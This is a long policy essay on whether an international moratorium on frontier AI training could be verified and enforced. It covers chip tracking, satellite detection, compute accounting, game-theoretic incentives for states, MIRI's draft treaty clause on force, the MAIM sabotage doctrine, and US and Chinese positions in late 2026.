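Governments could probably detect a very large secret training site with existing methods. They would struggle to find a few hundred hidden chips, and they have no tested way to learn what a rival's data centre is computing without seeing the rival's secrets. These gaps matter more if a treaty sets a low cap on training, because a smaller site can then break the rule.

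### How large a hidden cluster must be

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training might use only about 40% of that capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data. A run of F operations on n chips therefore takes this many seconds:

F / (n × 0.4 × 10^15)

MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the treaty's cap of 10^24 operations. It would draw about 24 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking, which is about as much as 20 average American homes use. A cluster of 200,000 chips would draw 300 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

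| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 150 kW | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | 3.5 hours | 14 days |

A developer needs about 8,000 chips and 12 megawatts to finish a run of 10^26 operations, SB 1047's threshold, within a year. But a thousand chips could break the 10^24 cap in a month on 1.5 megawatts, so inspectors enforcing that cap can't look only for giant buildings.

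### Factories and sales records

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could record most new AI chips and track each one to a monitored data centre. The inspectors would also need access to factories in China, which makes some AI chips itself.

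No such international register exists. Governments rely on export licences and sellers' records, which can lead them to a suspicious buyer, but only slowly. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later, and the investigation was still open in November 2026.

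On 16 November the department began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users. That gives officials a better record of who is renting the chips, but the record depends on honest declarations and does not cover what the customers compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could not feasibly build a secret chip factory instead, at least for now, because modern chip plants are so large and complex. Smuggling is the more realistic danger. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow.

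### Chips already sold

Tracking new chips does not cover the millions already in use. The research organisation Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

An inventory could be 99% complete and still miss 202,000 chips, enough for the 300-megawatt cluster above. The missing chips would probably be in many places, but Scher and colleagues are right that the danger depends on how many are missing, not on their share of the total. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has traced just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

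In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise governments to concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain and small data centres may be able to work together as one. In their low-tech method, owners declare their chips, and inspectors count them and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed.

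The high-tech method is for a chip to report its own location. Servers around the world send it messages and time the replies. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres, since the signal has to travel both ways. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. If its owner extracts the key, a machine elsewhere can answer in its place, which is why Scher and Thiergart think chips would first need better protection against tampering.

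Barnett warns that a state expecting a moratorium could stockpile chips beforehand to evade it, and that many states may refuse to declare chips at sensitive military sites.

### Power, heat and satellite images

Satellites are the only physical detection method in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison that a government can use without any cooperation. The most obvious sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers, which few buildings of that size have.

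The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 megawatts as roughly the limit of reliable detection. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 chips, assuming about one kilowatt per chip, but at 1.5 kilowatts per chip the figure would be about 6,700. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

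Below that size, the signs fade quickly. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside, and the suspected state can close its airspace.

Electricity records help investigators find data centres because a data centre uses a large, steady amount of power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some using as much as 500 megawatts. Investigators also need the utility's records, which a government breaking the treaty could withhold or falsify.

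These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A state could put chips inside an industrial complex or military base that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips could exceed the 10^24 cap in three days, so satellites are far more useful for enforcing a cap of 10^26 than one of 10^24.

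### Inspectors inside the building

Inspectors could start work without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as "currently deployable" and notes that Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to periodic visits. But inspections take a lot of labour, and occasional visits don't provide continuous monitoring.

Continuous observation matters more for AI than for most weapons because violations can happen quickly. A centre with 200,000 chips could pass the 10^24 cap in a few hours. Monthly visits would confirm that the chips were still there but reveal little about how they had been used. The IAEA already supplements its visits to nuclear plants with round-the-clock surveillance, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent.

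Stronger inspections would include taking some chips apart to look for hidden changes, and monitoring designed to catch an operator who deceives inspectors. Miles Brundage and colleagues include both in the highest of four levels of AI auditing, a level they consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The simplest way to evade any inspection is still to keep the chips at a site that inspectors do not know about or may not enter.

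### What the chips are computing

The draft treaty permits inference on existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish it from banned training on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that there is too little unexplained chip time for a banned training run.

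At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its operator could not account for 10% of them, those hours would be enough for a violation. If the operator spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.2% of the chips' time to rule it out, or 99.96% at a centre with 200,000 chips.

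Such precision is unrealistic if inspectors rely only on rough signs such as power use. They could check selected entries by rerunning the declared work and comparing the results. That requires the operator's code and data, and a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

It might be easier to limit the chips' connections. Chips training a model constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Customers could still use existing models, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, though better methods of training over slow connections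 would make the limit less effective.

Other designs would record what the chips do. In one, a secure processor attached to an AI chip would save snapshots of the chip's memory and destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that solutions for monitoring known chips were still not finalised.

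*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a declared cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence for checking the operator's claims. The design does not cover finding undeclared chips.

If no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the operator to turn the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stay off. This would work with today's technology, so a total halt is easier to check than one that allows existing models to run. But hospitals and businesses would lose the models that the moratorium was meant to let them keep.

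### Checking on researchers

A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm with pen and paper. The draft treaty would let inspectors interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that do similar work. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors examine the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows, since an unfamiliar method there would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

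Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because other agreements have used them. Checking compliance is easier in a small field. David Luan, who then led an Amazon research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If 20 of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town, colleagues and intelligence agencies might well notice.

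Compliance would be hardest to check in secret state programmes. Barnett notes that governments unwilling to open military data centres may also refuse access to classified research, and that researchers could move to countries that do not cooperate. Whistleblowers in authoritarian states would risk much more than their jobs. Barnett also warns that monitoring researchers would achieve much less if AI systems did the research.

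### Many small sites and better algorithms

Five years of training on 16 chips seems safe only if those chips can't be combined with chips at other sites. Developers have been learning to train one model across separate sites over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports a simulation in which a well-funded developer could exceed the 10^24 cap within two years while keeping every site below the 16-chip limit. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments, and nobody has demonstrated this kind of evasion under a real inspection regime.

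Rahman, who also works at MIRI, proposes registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, since large models need a lot of memory. He also recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection. These measures make sense because the developer still has to buy the chips and pay people to run them, even if no single site looks suspicious. Internet providers could look for traffic between the sites, but Barnett thinks a competent developer might disguise it.

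Better algorithms make a fixed cap less effective, and they also let hidden sites be smaller. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, and the highest is sixtyfold. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today, enough for satellites to find the site. With a threefold yearly gain, 1,000 chips would be enough after about 25 months, and with a sixtyfold gain, after about seven. Satellites would then probably miss the site, even if the treaty's drafters had lowered the cap in time. A moratorium that relied on satellite imagery would therefore have to restrict research successfully, which is among the hardest parts of a moratorium to verify.

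### Inspection and secrets

An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn things the state has good reason to hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security services protected him. An army that depends on AI might likewise refuse to disclose where its chips are, because an enemy could then target them.

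Companies also have secrets to protect, because a full record of a training run would show competitors how the developer built the model. An inspector with access to the machines might steal the weights, which would spread the most capable models to more countries. Scher and colleagues propose adjusting inspection methods for facilities that are sensitive for national security. That may persuade more governments to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these facilities.

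Harack and colleagues think technology could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Simple verification devices in each data centre would record evidence, and a separate centre that both sides had checked would analyse it without showing inspectors the underlying data. The researchers also suggest a way to monitor chips closely while concealing their exact locations. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing governments or companies to expose their secrets.

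China and the United States would still have to trust the devices, and each would have reason to suspect the other's equipment in its data centres. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, therefore consider how to develop verification methods that both countries could trust. They say that some of the available methods are more mature than others, and they call for more research and testing.

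### Closer to missiles or to germs?

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows what inspectors can do with large objects that governments agree to count. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile, and their hosts showed them its top with a cover over each warhead, so that they could count the warheads without learning how they worked. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

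The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

Harack and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of verification. The major powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Inspectors would also have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including their trade secrets, because the same work can be used for defence or attack.

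| | New START | Biological Weapons Convention | AI moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Nothing, as there are no inspectors | Chips and operations |
| Does banned work need special facilities? | Yes | No, ordinary laboratories can do much of it | No, inference chips can also train models |
| How small can a violation be? | One extra warhead, which changes little | One laboratory | About 1,000 chips for a month at 10^24 operations |
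| Could one secret violation be decisive? | Very unlikely | The major powers thought not | Possibly, according to the treaty's supporters |

AI hardware resembles nuclear weapons more than biological ones, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories and big clusters need a lot of power. For this reason, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's tools one by one. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in a building and find traces of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but this tool, one of the agency's best, has no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip used to train a banned model looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions.

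Verifying the computation itself is more like verifying biological research. The same equipment can do permitted and forbidden work, companies guard the details, and a trained model is small enough to copy and hide. Barnett adds that a state could not prove it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. So a cap of 10^26 operations would for now be closer to nuclear arms control, while a cap of 10^24 already has many of the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention. As algorithms improve, the higher cap would increasingly have those problems too.

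Rules for military AI are even harder for inspectors to check. In November 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen that humans must remain involved in major military decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious effort.

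Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres, where they think states cannot verify rules about computations today but could after five years' work. Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic, since they think verification of many AI agreements is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon. They differ mostly over how much access inspectors would have. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, which would allow intrusive inspections to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will insist on secrecy, so verification has to wait for the technology.

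Experts also differ because they ask for different levels of certainty. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told senators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he still supported a missile treaty. That was reasonable because a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance of power. Someone who believes that one secret project could lead to human extinction will want much stronger proof than Shultz did. If the aim is only to slow a race between large companies, a few undetected violations could be acceptable, and chip records and satellite images could provide much of the evidence needed.

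## Would states join, comply and enforce?

By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to stop developing more capable AI. Whether either would join a moratorium and obey it depends on what its leaders expect to gain by continuing development alone and how far they trust the other side to stop. If a state refused, MIRI's draft treaty would let members sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort.

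### A game for two states

Suppose two states can each pause or race. The table shows how well one state does under each combination of choices, on an arbitrary scale where higher numbers are better.

| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause AI development or race. A state that races gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause doesn't solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the promise.

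Now suppose leaders come to believe that racing alone ends in disaster for everyone and is worth only 1. A state that expects the other to pause then prefers to pause too, so a joint pause is stable. A joint race is also stable, because a lone pauser still gets 0. The outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. If a state thinks the other will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 1 either way, so it should pause if q is above one third.

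More generally, if racing alone is worth T, and T is less than 3, a state should pause when:

q > 1/(4 − T)

If T is 2, the state must be more than 50% sure that the other state will pause. If T is 2.5, it must be more than 67% sure, and if T is 3 or higher, no amount of trust is enough. So two people who agree about how governments behave can still disagree about whether a moratorium is feasible if one thinks superintelligence is much more dangerous.

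The lone pauser's 0 is questionable. If the racer's AI destroys everyone, the state that paused is no worse off than the one that raced. Pausing leaves it worse off only if the racer keeps control of its AI and uses it to dominate. Leaders may fear domination more than a shared disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think it could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By contrast, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

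Verification can make a pause stable even if leaders aren't afraid of a disaster. Go back to the first table, and suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d. The other state then resumes racing, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is worth:

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

The expected value of cheating is less than the 3 from complying if d, the chance of detection, is above one third, so inspectors could miss more than half of all violations and still deter cheating. But if leaders think that the first superintelligence would bring permanent dominance, worth 100 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 98% of violations. Inspections are therefore least likely to reassure the people who expect superintelligence to do the most for their country.

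The United States and China also have different things to lose from a pause. The United States would lose some of the value of its lead, while China would have to accept being behind. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, a view that treats racing as a safety measure.

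### Making it expensive to stay out

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, accepts that one reckless project outside the agreement could make everyone else's restraint worthless. Partial membership might increase the danger, because only careful states would slow down. Researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, and companies there could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. Member states might also secretly move their research abroad.

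The team proposes rewarding countries that join and penalizing those that stay out. Poorer members would get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for harmless uses, and the richest members would cover most of the early cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Members could also arrest people for doing banned research, including people who had moved to a country outside the treaty to do it.

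An embargo of this kind could work well against a small country. AI chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that can't buy more gradually loses its ability to train large models. But the embargo depends on China joining. The team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for any outsider to make the best AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies.

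If China did not join, the coalition would be trying to cut off chips to a country that makes some of its own and can retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after Washington tightened its chip controls in November. China could again restrict exports of rare earths or of minerals that chipmakers use, such as gallium and germanium. Bessent also reported that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can get under licence, because China is developing its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but each new restriction gives it another reason to catch up, and an embargo won't deter a country that no longer wants to buy the chips.

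### Article XII and the use of force

If sanctions fail, Article XII of the draft would let any member take "protective actions" against a state or group that breaks the treaty's limits to build superintelligence, even a state that has not joined. According to the text published by If Anyone Builds It, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware.

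Under the article, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state may not use force to take territory or overthrow a government. The state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it may delay publication for security reasons.

These conditions have large gaps. The duty to try other measures does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the article itself gives the speed of the threat as the reason for pre-emptive action. A single member decides whether the evidence is credible, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews that decision only afterwards, with no deadline.

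Another clause requires states to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, since they forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission seems to require it. The difference would matter if the data centre also served hospitals.

The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, although it is doubtful that training a model could count as an armed attack or an imminent one. They can't solve this by writing a new right into their own treaty, because a treaty does not bind states that haven't accepted it and the Charter prevails where the two conflict. Members would promise not to retaliate against a protective action, but a non-member could treat the bombing of its data centre as an armed attack, defend itself, and ask its allies for help.

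Members are a slightly easier case, because they would have agreed to the article in advance. The African Union's founding treaty similarly allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. But there the members' assembly decides, while under Article XII one government could act alone. The Security Council could give clear legal authority for a strike, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto it.

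Escalation is a bigger problem than the law. The states with the most AI chips, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. An attack on a small non-member would be much less dangerous, but also less necessary, because such a state, under embargo, is unlikely to have enough chips to build superintelligence.

Its supporters could reply that leaders who expected a rival to lose control of a superintelligence would consider an attack anyway, and that agreed limits are better than none. That is a reasonable argument for having some rule, but it would equally support a stricter one, such as requiring several members to approve any attack in advance.

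### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer) think that states can restrain one another without a treaty. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret.

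They propose relying on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build a superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control, so they have good reason to sabotage the project. If every government expects this, none will try. The paper describes an escalation ladder with five steps:

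- spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or quietly spoiling a training run;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants;
- physical attacks on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers, but that governments must maintain it. They want each side to explain its escalation ladder to the other and build its data centres far from cities. They also want the powers to agree not to put data centres in fortified bunkers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Burying a data centre would in any case make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack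 it during that time.

In the game, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If a rival has probability s of disabling the project, which would leave the racer with 0, racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − s). This is less than 3 when s is above 25%, so even a fairly unreliable threat would be enough to deter a state from racing alone, unless the payoff for doing so is much larger than 4.

Critics object that the nuclear comparison doesn't hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates with the weapons that survived. A state sabotaging an AI project has to act beforehand, on uncertain evidence that a training run is about to produce something dangerous. If it waits too long, the threat is useless, and if it acts on a false alarm, it may start a war. Nuclear deterrence also works without anyone using the weapons, whereas states might have to sabotage one project after another.

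Sabotage may also only delay AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer that lost a data centre could continue elsewhere if it had kept copies of its code and weights. Attacks can also lead to inspectors losing access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

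MAIM has much the same verification problem as the moratorium it is meant to replace. A state needs at least as much information to decide when to sabotage a project as an inspector needs to certify a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognise this, since they want inspections and even "joint off-switches" to make MAIM more stable, and don't expect the standoff to last for decades. With those additions, MAIM starts to resemble an arms-control agreement that governments enforce by sabotage. It may still be easier to start than a treaty, because a government can prepare to sabotage a rival without anyone's permission.

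### North Korea and the ozone layer

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea went on to build an arsenal that outside analysts estimate at about 50 warheads.

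The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with states that pursue forbidden technology. But North Korea got the weapons, even though sanctions made it much poorer. The world has lived with a nuclear North Korea for 20 years, whereas the team believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by its standard an AI treaty that worked only as well as the effort to stop North Korea would have failed.

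The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks better as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, three of which never joined the treaty. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and then joined. An AI treaty with a similar record might reduce the number of dangerous projects to a few, which would be valuable if the danger grows with the number of competitors.

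The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the more encouraging precedent. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. They have since eliminated about 99% of the production and use of these chemicals. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. The MIRI team proposes similar incentives but doesn't cite this treaty.

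Even the Montreal Protocol had a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. The treaty survived because a few years of cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

States also had stronger incentives to join and comply with the Montreal Protocol than they would have with an AI moratorium. No country could dominate the world by continuing to make CFCs after others stopped, so it had little to gain from doing so. American officials estimated that the United States would benefit from cutting CFCs even if other countries did nothing. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes. AI companies could keep selling existing models, but they have no obvious substitute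 for more capable ones. A moratorium would look more like the Montreal Protocol if governments came to see superintelligence as a form of pollution, and more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they saw it as a weapon.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

The American government saw superintelligence mainly as a prize. In a September post linked in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. He also claimed that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had said his country would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Someone who believes both things has no reason to pause, because he sees little danger in racing and expects China to race.

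Trump has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred name for AI.) He was slightly more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful".

China's official position sounds more worried but does not include a pause. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, prominent Chinese experts opposed calls by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI down, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in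 yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, put development first and would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation.

These experts don't speak for the Chinese government, and they did not dismiss the danger. The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself. This leaves room for agreements on standards and incidents but gives an American president little reason to think China would join a moratorium.

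The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. They held their first dialogue on it in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to the United States that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the talks would also cover sharing test methods.

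The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had confirmed their next meeting for 27 November. In early December there was still no confirmation that it had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel falls far short of a moratorium, but it could help with trust, which the game suggests is half of the problem. A government that truthfully reported an embarrassing accident would give the other side some reason to believe its later reports. Smaller bargains could also help. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested starting with farm trade, which is easier to agree on than AI and could build mutual trust.

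Other governments have asked for more. In his *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls for pacing and coordination made at the United Nations in September, but wanted "practical solutions". Countries without large AI companies give up little by supporting a slowdown, so their support is weak evidence that the United States or China would agree to one.

### What companies and voters want

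The heads of the leading American companies had gone further than the US president. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. On 30 November he called for a law letting the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train successors. He argued that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply, UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

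Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they also wanted common standards so that companies taking time over safety would not fall behind faster competitors. OpenAI said its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

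These companies are describing the first version of the game. Each says it would like to slow down but would fall behind competitors if it did so alone, and each asks the government to bind everybody. A government can do that within its own country, where it can punish defectors, but no government can do it for the whole world. Amodei wants to deal with foreign competition by holding China back, and he supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and other technology. Those controls might make a domestic slowdown safer for the United States, but they are unlikely to make China more willing to join one.

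There are reasons to be sceptical of the companies. Gong Ke said that evidence and market conditions, not calls from powerful people with interests at stake, should set the pace of AI. Rules that a large company can afford to follow may keep smaller ones out of the market. But Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, and delaying its next model is an expensive way to influence regulation.

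Several politicians wanted to go much further than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December and again demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that Congress should not wait until 2027. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

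Many voters appear to favour caution. In a survey of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as fast as possible. The survey doesn't show how many would still want America to stop if China carried on, which is the choice a president would face.

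### Four objections to a moratorium

People who accept that superintelligence is dangerous may still think a moratorium is a bad strategy. Their simplest objection is that it rewards whoever cheats. The MIRI team's chip controls address this fairly well for a small country outside the treaty, which the team thinks would need many years of research to overcome its lack of chips, but much less well for a member with hundreds of thousands of chips. The team recognises that other members might abandon the treaty and join the race if they were unsure they could stop such a member's project.

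AI capabilities might also jump when a moratorium ended, because algorithms could improve while training large models was banned. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years, a training run the size of GPT-4's would achieve what previously required 243 times as much computing power. Society would then have weeks to adapt to changes that might otherwise have taken years.

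That is probably an overestimate, because the ban would slow research too. But a fixed end date would create another problem. If both states knew the ban would expire on 1 January, each would want its chips and staff ready in December. Each would expect the other to do this and so start in November, then in October, and so on. A ban that ended only when certain conditions were met would partly avoid this, because nobody would know the date in advance.

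The third objection is that enforcement would concentrate power. The states that controlled the chips would decide who could use them and for what, and could bomb those who disagreed. Poorer members would depend on the founders for access to the best computers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race might leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and controllable. If superintelligence is far away, the treaty would create a powerful international authority to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

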